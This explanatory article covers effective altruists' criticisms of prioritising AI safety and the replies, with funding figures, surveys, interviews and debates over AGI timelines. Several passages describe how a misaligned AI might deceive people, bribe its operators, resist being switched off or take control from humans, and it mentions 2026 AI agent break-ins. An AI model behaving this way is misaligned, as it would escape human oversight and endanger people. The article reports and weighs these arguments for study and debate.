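# Effective altruists' criticisms of prioritising AI safety, and the replies

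## What is the case for AI safety, and which effective altruists criticise it?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. Much of the movement's money still buys mosquito nets, malaria medicine and vitamin A for children in poor countries. A growing share goes to AI safety, which means research, policy work and advocacy to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Some effective altruists think this is a mistake, or that the case for it is weaker than it looks, and have been arguing about it with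 their colleagues since at least 2012.

Both sides mostly share a method. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, a member's account of the movement, Olvera (2026) reduces it to asking how many people an idea would help, whether others have already taken it up, whether it would go ahead even if the movement paid nothing, and whether it holds up when tested. Effective altruists usually condense these questions into three tests for comparing causes: scale (how big the problem is), neglectedness (how few resources it gets) and tractability (how far extra work would help). Whether an idea would go ahead anyway is a question of counterfactual impact, the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. For example, a donor who pays for bed nets that a government was about to buy has very little counterfactual impact.

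The three tests also have a more exact form, as a product:

good done per extra dollar = scale × tractability × neglectedness

In this formula, scale is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources. A million dollars is a 10% increase for a field with $10 million and a 0.1% increase for a field with $1 billion, so other things being equal, the same gift does more good in the smaller field.

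Effective altruists judge projects that may fail by their expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a donor can give a million dollars either to a health charity that would certainly save 200 lives or to a riskier project with a one in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people. The riskier project has an expected value of 1,000 lives, five times the charity's, even though in 999 cases out of 1,000 the money achieves nothing. But this result depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance is one in 10,000, the project's expected value drops to 100 lives, half the charity's.

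An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent every later generation from existing. Effective altruists disagree about how much the second loss matters. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Counting those lives makes the stakes so large that, for a longtermist, a very small cut in the probability of extinction can outweigh any certain benefit to people alive today.

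### The risk argument in three steps

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or better. Misaligned AI has goals or behaviour that its makers did not intend. The worry behind much of the movement's AI work is that a system more capable than its makers could pursue something they did not want.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote one of the clearest statements of this argument in order to look for holes in it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the argument in three steps.

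1. If people build superhuman AI, any given system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it selects its actions because they bring about some outcome.
2. If people build goal-directed superhuman AI, the outcomes it aims for will probably be about as bad, by human lights, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because the systems will be able to take control of it from humans.

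Grace gives three reasons for expecting goal-directed systems. First, they are useful, especially commercially, because a user can give them an objective and leave the planning to them. Second, machine learning may produce them without anyone intending it. Third, what philosophers call coherence arguments suggest that a system with some goal-directedness may become more goal-directed over time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up where it started, but poorer. A system that detects such inconsistencies in its own preferences therefore has a reason to correct them.

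An AI's goals could be bad because nobody has a way to direct a machine towards human goals, and goals that are only close to ours may be no good. One reason to think so is instrumental convergence, the thesis that some means, such as power and survival, serve so many goals that most capable agents will pursue them. An AI with almost any aim would then have a reason to control everything. Another is the idea that value is "fragile", so that an entity with values similar to ours would still create a future worth almost nothing to us. Bad goals can also look fine for a while. Grace's example is an AI whose sole objective is to maximise company revenue, which might earn its owners money for some time before it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. Even if humanity settled on acceptable goals, developers know no procedure for giving a powerful system any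 specific goal, and training may well leave it with a different one.

Grace describes a fast and a slow route for the last step, and the argument needs only one of them. On the fast route, AI uses exceptional skill at designing technology or at strategic scheming to destroy humanity, perhaps after an "intelligence explosion" in which it repeatedly improves itself. On the slow route, AI systems gather power and resources because they are far more intelligent than people, until people no longer decide what happens.

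Grace finds gaps in all of this, starting with how vague "goal-directed" is, though she allows that somebody may be able to fill them. Because the argument starts with an "if", how urgent the problem is depends on timelines, the forecasts of when AGI or similarly powerful AI will arrive. The argument also covers only AI that pursues bad goals of its own. Olvera reports that when she asks people in AI safety how likely doom is, they tend to talk about power grids, nuclear weapons, bioweapons or the health of democracy. Some of those dangers require only a malicious person with a capable tool, so refuting all three steps of the argument would not refute that part of the case for AI safety.

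### From a real risk to a first priority

Even if the three steps hold, they don't show that AI safety should get more of the movement's resources than malaria does. Showing that requires comparing the two causes, usually on the three tests of scale, neglectedness and tractability. Few problems can match extinction in scale, and for years advocates could point out that the field was neglected, with a tiny staff and budget. Tractability is harder to show, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a paper on AI alignment has averted, whereas a charity that hands out nets can count the nets and, with a good trial, the deaths averted.

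Expected value is supposed to make up for the uncertainty. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, described its early reasoning in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He recalled that AI might shape everything, and that this was "a low probability, but a really big outcome", which justified the attention. Like the case for the riskier project in the example above, this argument depends on multiplying a small probability by a huge outcome, and it has the same weakness if the probability is wrong.

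Not every advocate now relies on longtermism or tiny probabilities. Someone who thinks that AI has a ten per cent chance of killing everybody within a few decades can prioritise AI safety out of concern for people already alive. The funder Coefficient Giving has also grown more worried about how soon powerful AI will come. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) cites many experts who have moved towards thinking that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. A sceptic can accept that forecast and still doubt that such AI would turn against people.

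### The movement's spending on AI safety

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the movement's main funder. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. By its own figures, it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (bringing people and organisations into the field). In September 2026 it expected to pass $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

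AI safety received about a third of the funder's giving in 2025, which Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, puts at just over $1 billion across all causes. The share for 2026 is probably below half, although it looks close to half if the total is the $2 billion that Smith reports the funder was on track to give away. Some promised money must fall outside that total. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, records that Coefficient Giving has promised a further $1 billion for 2026 alone, and $4.5 billion from 2026 through 2028, to programmes chosen by GiveWell, an evaluator of global health charities. The $1 billion for 2026, the AI commitments and more than $150 million for biosecurity already add up to more than $2 billion. Both the AI and global poverty budgets have grown, which rules out the simple story that AI has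 taken money away from the global poor. The remaining question is where additional money should go.

That question may soon concern much larger sums. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If the new donors gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion. Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for this money.

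People are harder to count than money. AI safety organisations had roughly 1,100 full-time staff in September 2025, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from around 400 in 2022. These figures give a rough size for the AI safety field, not for the effective altruism movement. They include government bodies such as the European AI Office and miss academics who do similar work under another name. Olvera also notes that many newcomers join because they care about AI and have no interest in effective altruism. Still, the movement influences careers as well as funding. Its best-known career adviser, 80,000 Hours, now focuses mostly on AI.

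### The inside critics

Inside critics, who include former members, are people who have worked for the movement's organisations, identify with it, or argue as participants in its forums. They generally accept that one should try to do the most good and reason carefully about how, so when they object to AI safety, they object to particular premises. This distinguishes them from the Trump administration officials who denounced effective altruism in autumn 2026. Nolan and Forlini describe those attacks as a way to discredit worries about AI before the worries lead to legislation.

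Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, argued in 2012 that the Singularity Institute, then the main organisation concerned with AI risk, did not deserve donors' money. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist and effective altruist, left a 2015 effective altruism conference worried that AI was displacing global poverty as a priority. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, went through the longtermist arguments for AI work in a long podcast interview, then took questions about it from other members on the movement's forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*. Grace, mentioned earlier, is another critic. Nuño Sempere, a professional forecaster, published a list of his doubts about existential risk from AI in 2023. David Thorstad, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre with close ties to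 the movement, has written a series of papers and blog posts against the reasoning that makes existential risk look overwhelmingly important. Magnus Vinding, a writer mainly concerned with reducing suffering, published a long critique of prioritising AI in 2018.

These seven effective altruists are sceptics because they doubt the case for AI safety or the priority it gets, but they do not oppose AI safety, and their estimates of the risk differ widely. A sceptic can find most of the arguments for a conclusion poor and still think it roughly right. Karnofsky changed his mind about the cause, and in a later interview with 80,000 Hours he argued for safety standards that would require developers to measure a system's dangers before deploying it. Garfinkel went on to direct the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea (2023) introduced him as someone who takes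 the existential risk seriously but criticises many of the arguments for it. A few months after her list of counterarguments, Grace published an essay urging her colleagues to consider slowing AI down.

### Four kinds of criticism

Some sceptics argue that the risk is overstated. They dispute one or more of Grace's three steps, or the forecasts of when powerful AI will come. If they are right, the probability of catastrophe is lower, but it would have to be much lower to change what a donor should do, because even a one per cent chance of extinction would be an enormous problem.

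Others, who may accept the risk at least for the sake of argument, argue that it does not justify prioritising AI safety over other causes. They question the use of expected value when probabilities are tiny, the weight given to future lives, or whether a field that receives a billion dollars a year from one funder is still neglected. Matthews and Thorstad belong mostly in this group.

A more practical complaint is that AI safety work does not help, or does harm. Karnofsky made this complaint as part of his 2012 critique, where he doubted that the organisation he criticised would reduce the danger it warned about. Critics who make this complaint may still think the risk is very high, and the higher the risk, the worse it is if well-meant work speeds up the technology.

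Finally, some sceptics distrust the community's judgement. Sempere's doubts are largely about how the movement formed its views, in a small group of people who read the same arguments and select colleagues who find them convincing. If this criticism is right, donors have reason to give less weight to the community's estimates and more to what they would have believed without them, though it cannot show that the risk is small.

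## How common is scepticism among effective altruists, and what reasons do they give?

Unlike the seven critics named above, many effective altruists who doubt the case for AI safety never publish anything about it. Lukas Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists with such doubts for *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*. He included only people who thought that developing general AI could not plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside deliberate misuse, or that effective altruists overrate AI safety as a cause.

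He found them through the movement's subreddit, its Facebook group, and the Slack channels of EA Groups and EA Germany. Most were only moderately involved, with 65% spending five hours a week or less on effective altruism, including any high-impact job, and 15% spending more than 20 hours. Sixty percent had spent a total of 50 hours or less reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. A quarter worked professionally with AI or were training to, and another 20% worked with it as a small part of their job. A reader of the study commented that people with more exposure to the subject might have offered better arguments.

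These interviews are valuable for the range of reasons they collect, mostly in the interviewees' own words, but they don't show how common scepticism is or which reasons are most popular. Trötzmüller recruited only sceptics, with an invitation that asked whether they thought concerns about advanced AI were "overblown". He did not count how often each reason came up, and several remarks under one heading may come from a single person. He had planned to report agreement with each screening question, but most people who discussed whether AI safety was overrated kept returning to how likely extinction was. Trötzmüller himself believed in a substantial risk and wanted to help advocates explain it better. Only a few of the arguments seemed convincing to him, and his own view hardly changed.

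### Reasons to think that a catastrophe is implausible

Several interviewees thought that AGI was a long way off. One argued that programs like GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, capture statistical relationships, and that this is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Since nobody knows what else is needed, better statistical learning is, in this person's view, no evidence that AGI is getting closer. The same person saw little difference between worrying about AGI in 2022 and worrying about it after the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Another didn't expect AGI until scientists understand how the brain works. A translator pointed out that people had predicted for decades that machines would take over translation, but that the machines' output still needed correcting.

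Others thought physical limits would hold AI back. They said that chips are approaching the smallest size at which transistors work, and that something as complex as a human mind would need enormous amounts of power. They also said that an AI without a body would need people to act for it, and would have to find money to pay them without anyone noticing. One interviewee could not see how an AGI could destroy a desk, let alone humanity.

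Some pointed to human oversight. They expected companies to use AGI as a tool, with someone checking each solution before anyone carried it out. If the AI tried to bribe its operator, there would be other operators. As a last resort, people could switch it off. One interviewee argued that a machine learning system would have no reason to resist this unless its training somehow penalised being turned off.

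The interviewees also contradicted each other. One thought alignment would be easy, because developers could define an AI's objective to rule out gathering resources. Another thought it was hopeless, because human goals conflict and keep changing. A third expected some alignment by default, because AI learns from material that people wrote and would absorb some of their morality. Some expected civilisation to collapse before anyone built AGI, and some thought AGI's benefits would outweigh the danger.

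### Reasons to think that the movement overrates AI safety

Many interviewees accepted that AI could cause extinction but still thought that AI safety got too much attention or money.

Interviewees often asked for more evidence. One called the extinction scenarios a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over money by promising an enormous reward that almost certainly does not exist. Another wanted to know which AI systems had already gone wrong, and how. A third could read GiveWell's reports before donating to the charities it recommends, and wanted something comparable from AI safety, such as a set of equations or a clearly stated technical problem. "I don't want to read short stories by Eliezer Yudkowsky any more," this person said. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky criticised in 2012.

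Even good evidence that AI is dangerous would not show that safety work reduces the danger. An interviewee who had worked in international development said that nice-sounding ideas without empirical backing tend to fail there, and often make things worse. This person saw no clear way for AI safety work to lower the risk. Another thought that small research institutes could contribute little because they had no access to the most advanced models, and that funders should try to influence the large AI companies and their regulators instead. Someone who had joined the movement because of global poverty objected to cash prizes for imagining future worlds with AI, and asked how many children the money could have saved.

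Several interviewees distrusted the community itself. One said it looked like a cult around Yudkowsky. Another traced most of the arguments back to a few admired thinkers and noticed that people outside the movement didn't seem to reach the same beliefs on their own. A more sympathetic explanation was that AI safety is exciting, high-status work, and that people who have put years into it don't want to find out that the problem is small. (Euan McLean later asked AI safety experts about their own movement's mistakes.)

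Some interviewees also worried that the movement was pushing more people towards AI safety than the field had jobs for, including some who would do more good elsewhere, and that those who failed to find a job might feel guilty. Others admired the people already working on AI safety and trusted them to solve the problem without more help.

### Which reasons has AI progress overtaken?

Trötzmüller published the interviews in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The claim that progress is slow has held up worst since then. In *Hurtling through 2026*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) checked forecasts she had made in January about what AI could do by the end of the year. By early March, her forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. By August, AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems.

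This progress came without neuroscientists first explaining the brain. General intelligence may still require a missing ingredient, but the interviewees' examples of what machines could not do have proved wrong. One interviewee said that if you asked a computer when AGI would arrive, it might repeat some expert's answer but would never make a reasonable prediction of its own, because it would not understand how many fields the question involves. Cotra had two AI models do much of the work of scoring her forecasts.

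Two of the other reasons look weaker because of what companies now do. One interviewee could not understand why anyone would let an AI both devise a solution and carry it out, but companies now sell AI agents that write code, run it and act on the results. Another asked who would spend megawatts on running an AGI when the same computers could do something else, but AI companies now build data centres that draw hundreds of megawatts. Human oversight and physical limits may still matter, but arguments based on them cannot assume that companies would not want to do these things.

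Progress in AI has also weakened one argument against prioritising AI safety. One interviewee opposed heavy spending because they thought AGI was probably more than 50 years away, but would have supported a great deal of effort if convinced that it was about 20 years away. By that standard, anyone who accepts the much shorter timelines of the experts Coefficient Giving cites should want to spend more.

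The request for examples of AI going wrong is easier to meet than it was in 2022. Olvera describes people in AI safety whose job is to log AI failures or study when models break. The confidence that existing researchers would solve the problem also looks misplaced, at least if those researchers are right about their own field. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (AE Studio, 2024) found that alignment researchers generally did not think current research was on track to solve alignment.

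Advances in AI do not by themselves settle whether the technology would turn against people, whether safety work helps, or whether the community's judgement is sound. One objection has become stronger because Open Philanthropy's spending on AI has risen sharply since 2024. In 2022, an interviewee noted that AI safety had become a close second to global health in the funder's grants, and said that the justification should be in proportion to the money.

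### How effective altruists rank AI against other causes

Surveys give a better idea of how many effective altruists have doubts. The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which is open to anyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism. Respondents rate how much effective altruists should prioritise each cause on a list, choosing from no resources, some resources, significant resources but less than the top priorities, near-top priority, and top priority. They rate each cause separately, so they can give several the top rating.

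The newest results come from about 1,850 people surveyed in 2024 (Ballan, 2026, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*). About 70% rated AI risks a top or near-top priority, and about 70% said the same of global health and poverty. Slightly more people gave AI risks the top rating, 35% compared with 30%.

About three in ten respondents therefore rated AI lower than a near-top priority, so by this measure scepticism about AI's priority is a substantial minority view. *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports on a smaller survey from the winter of 2023–24, with about 600 participants, not all of whom answered every question. Asked to divide the movement's resources among causes, respondents gave AI 23.2% on average, second to global health and development at 29.7%. Elsey and Moss estimated that no more than about one in ten would give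 AI nothing. The average share is below AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025, although a single funder's budget is a poor measure of the whole movement's.

These questions cover only half of what Trötzmüller asked about, because none of them asks whether AI could plausibly cause extinction. Someone can put AI first without expecting disaster. Olvera's impression is that people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity are a loud minority, even within AI safety.

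Scepticism is more common among less engaged effective altruists than among highly engaged ones. Ballan reports that engagement predicts a respondent's priorities far better than any demographic factor. The table compares respondents who described their engagement as considerable or high with everyone else. "Longtermist causes" include AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, so the figures are only a rough guide to views about AI.

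| | More engaged | Less engaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes (2022) | 47% | 26% |
| Gave their highest rating only to near-term causes such as global poverty (2022) | 13% | 31% |
| Average share of resources for longtermist causes (2024) | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| Average share of resources for near-term causes that help people (2024) | 29.6% | 45.8% |

Advocates could read this as a sign that people come to see the importance of AI as they learn more. But it could also mean that sceptics drift away or never get involved. Some evidence supports both explanations. Among members who had changed their favoured cause by 2019, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and most seem to have moved towards the long-term future. In the same year, differing views about causes were the second most common reason members gave for their reduced interest in the movement.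 If sceptics leave, a survey of the remaining members will undercount them.

Sceptics and advocates also seem to differ in whom they trust. Ballan reports that people who wanted the movement to defer to mainstream experts on most topics tended to give AI a lower priority. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees similarly reasoned that if AI safety were really such an issue, more people would say so.

AI has risen far in these rankings. Global poverty clearly ranked first in 2015. In 2019, AI still received fewer top ratings than either global poverty or climate change (*EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*). By 2022, when about 3,000 people answered, AI was close behind global poverty overall and had the highest average rating among more engaged respondents. In 2024, AI and global poverty were level. Some of this change may be because different people answer the survey each time.

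In early 2024, AE Studio, a company that works on alignment, surveyed about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause. Respondents considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. About 45% disagreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, and about 25% agreed. Because these were active members, the result seemed to contradict the pattern in the EA Survey.

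David Moss of Rethink Priorities disputed this reading. In his own data, the more than 500 people who worked for effective altruist organisations gave the highest priority to AI and biosecurity. He also thought "promising" was a poor measure of priority, because people can call every cause promising and may use the word more readily for young projects than for established ones. AE Studio's representative stood by the findings but agreed that the EA Survey, which was larger and asked more precise questions about resources, was a better guide to action.

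The two sides agreed that at least a significant minority of effective altruists thinks the movement has gone too far towards AI and other longtermist causes. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers (2024), in *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, had found signs of this when they invited 398 members to explain any dissatisfaction with the community. Of the 304 who did, 16% gave an excessive focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism as a very important reason, almost as many as the 18% who mentioned scandals. They responded a little over a year after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors.

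## Will powerful AI come soon, and will it come suddenly?

Several of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed thought that AGI was a long way off, mostly on general grounds. In 2023, two teams made a similar case with numbers, one on the movement's forum and the other in an entry to Open Philanthropy's AI essay contest. If they are right, the problem is less urgent. Other sceptics have argued about how AGI will arrive, because people can correct their mistakes more easily if AI improves gradually than if one system leaps ahead.

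### What interest rates imply about timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, looked to the bond market for a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all public information.) They argue that people have little reason to save today if they expect to be vastly richer, or dead, in 20 years. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone soon, they would save less, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest.

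Economists write the relationship as

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real (after-inflation) interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. The term ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they may not live to see it, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

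Actual rates were far below that. The real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and in 2021 Britain sold a 50-year bond at minus 2.4%. Chow and colleagues also put Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecasts into a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty. They assumed a 2% yearly chance of transformative AI until 2030, rising to 4% later, and a 15% chance that such AI would cause extinction. This gave a 30-year rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% with no transformative AI. A 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 would have added 13 percentage points.

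Chow and colleagues argued that either investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors are wrong and anyone who expects it soon can profit by betting that interest rates will rise. Such a person could also borrow cheaply now and spend the money on AI safety. Chow and colleagues leaned towards trusting the market, because they estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone and doubted that skilled investors would leave that much unclaimed.

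A reply on the forum, *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, denies that investors could get rich this way. The bet ties up their capital until money no longer matters to them, because they are either dead or so rich that the winnings make little difference. A shrewd investor with short timelines would spend more instead, and one person's spending does not move interest rates. Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the bet pays off if other investors adopt short timelines before the AI arrives, so they thought declining it made sense only for someone who both expected AI to take over almost overnight and had a low opinion of markets.

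But investors may not have thought about the question. A forum commenter argued that AGI by the 2030s was a contrarian view, and that the people who traded on it controlled too little money to outweigh everyone else. In that case, low rates show that most investors were ignoring AGI, which is much weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than if they had considered it and found it unlikely. The historical evidence also covers only part of the argument. In four countries, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth, but there are no comparable data on extinction risk, so Chow and colleagues had to rely on studies of individuals. One found that people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Their figures also describe the bond market just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so applying the argument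 today requires current rates.

### Multiplying ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, listed ten things that would all have to happen for transformative AGI to arrive by 2043. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both thought AGI was possible, would probably arrive eventually and might threaten humanity's existence. But they thought the contest's judges, who put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%, were too high. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded.

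| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Companies massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
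| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The lowest figure, for running costs, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient. They expected hardware to improve by a factor of 100 at most within 15 years. They did not put the chance even lower because AGI might need far less computation than a brain, or far more. But this step alone doesn't explain the result, since the total would still be only 2.5% if the step were certain.

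Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always produces a small number. The method is valid only if each probability assumes success in all the earlier steps, and people easily forget to make that adjustment. If five steps each look 50% likely when considered alone, multiplying them gives 3%. But if success in the first step would make each of the other four 90% likely, for example because it produces AI that can help with the rest, the answer is 33%.

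They said they had made this adjustment. They assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, but would also face more war and regulation. They could have underestimated how much AI would help with the later steps, since they doubted that it would speed up hardware progress much.

The argument's bigger problem as an objection to AI safety is its definition of AGI. AI counted only if it could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost, and if companies were using it on a large scale by 2043. Language models that read and write as well as people would not qualify, nor would self-driving vehicles that could replace every driver. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed out that a superintelligence could attack humanity once, for instance with a virus, even if it was very expensive to run. They left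 this scenario aside because they thought the judges were worried about AI that does ordinary work in bulk. Someone could therefore accept their 0.4% estimate and still put AI safety first, because it is not the chance that dangerous AI will exist by 2043.

### The dispute over AI 2027

By 2025, sceptics were also arguing against forecasts of very short timelines. The best-known forecast was *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by the AI Futures Project in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. None of its forecasters had 2027 as their median date, but they considered it plausible and published simulations to support it. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist and forum writer, examined the code, concentrating on the forecast for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

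One of the forecast's two methods extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given success rate (here 80%), measured by how long they take a person. The simulations began with a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so that the second takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. On this curve, the time needed for n doublings, in months, is

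4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n gets, the total never reaches 45 months, so the curve goes to infinity in less than four years wherever it starts. As titotal pointed out, one could start with a horizon of a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years for a superhuman coder, and still forecast one before the end of 2029. The forecasters had not explained why they chose 10% and had treated the figure as certain. One of their arguments for acceleration, that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them, was actually a reason to expect less of it, because plotting models by release date then makes recent progress look faster than it was.

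Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, dropped the argument about release dates and agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. They still thought acceleration was plausible, because moving from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks probably takes an AI few new skills, while moving from one-day to ten-day tasks may take many. In their updated model, the median dates for a superhuman coder were 2029 and 2030, with a roughly 25–40% chance by the end of 2027. They still put that chance above 10% without the disputed curve. They said nobody could yet test all the relevant factors against data, and challenged critics to build a better model.

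Other readers mostly welcomed the critique. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts much of it, including the complaint about the curve, while *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* objects that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. If the result depends on a curve that the forecasters chose by intuition, the simulation adds little to that intuition. But this mainly makes the date of AGI more uncertain in both directions, and is no reason to expect it in 2050 instead.

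### Would gradual progress make AI safer?

Garfinkel was less concerned with when advanced AI would arrive than with how suddenly. In his 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted two pictures. In the "brain in a box" picture, AI remains fairly narrow until one developer suddenly produces a single system with roughly human general intelligence, which then quickly surpasses everything else. In the other, many systems gradually become able to do more tasks, companies and governments adopt them bit by bit, and nobody can point to the day AGI arrived. Garfinkel thought the classic arguments for AI risk relied on the first picture without giving good reasons to expect it.

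Gradual progress would give regulators time to learn from systems already in use, and safety researchers time to experiment on models much like the ones that worry them. Small failures would tend to come before large ones. If a training method produces AI that deceives people, weaker models should do it clumsily and get caught while the damage is limited. The AI break-ins of 2026 are warnings of this kind, including the one at the AI platform Hugging Face that METR (August 2026) examined in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. Such warnings help only if people act on them and powerful systems fail in the same ways as weak ones.

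Søren Elverlin answered Garfinkel in an 80-minute video presentation to the AISafety.com Reading Group. He said that a number of the arguments Garfinkel criticised do not appear in their supposed sources: Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and *The AI-Foom Debate*, an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. He also complained that an interview is too imprecise, and has too few references, for close criticism of a text. When the podcast's host pointed him to Garfinkel's written versions, Elverlin admitted that he had seen them and dismissed them early on, perhaps mistakenly. Even if he is right about the sources, that doesn't show that a sudden leap is likely.

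A more conciliatory commenter on the forum thought the classic arguments were not wrong, but that people had applied them too literally. According to the commenter, there is a good abstract argument that sufficiently capable AI would make progress much faster, but people wrongly concluded that the speed-up must happen suddenly and inside one particular system. The commenter compared the early arguments to the first years of a scientific field, when researchers have a vague picture and have yet to work out the details.

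Garfinkel partly agreed. He thought the intuitive core of the worry does not require a leap. If AI systems are more powerful than people and have different goals, people may be unable to stop them, and subtle differences in goals may be hard to rule out. But he did not accept that the classic arguments were merely incomplete. Yudkowsky and Hanson had both expected growth to become much faster, but disagreed about how sudden, extreme and localised the change would be. Garfinkel said that if a sudden and localised change is unlikely, the classic arguments contain a false premise. He also said that economists have not settled whether growth will speed up at all.

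Without a sudden jump, the case for AI risk is therefore weaker but not refuted. In Grace's slow scenario, people lose control over many years as AI systems accumulate power. Garfinkel himself noted that the argument in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, does not necessarily depend on a sudden jump.

Elverlin wanted the interviewer to press Garfinkel harder on one point. The interviewer had asked what would happen if programming AI was one of the things narrow AI systems became very good at, and Garfinkel had given a broad answer about doing science. But progress that had been gradual might become sudden once AI systems could program AI well.

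### Can self-improvement run away?

In the 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that its growth would then keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

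The sudden arrival of powerful AI would require extraordinary growth. In a model from Bostrom's book, AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad compares such curves with forecasts of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, researchers extrapolated the trend and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But by 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

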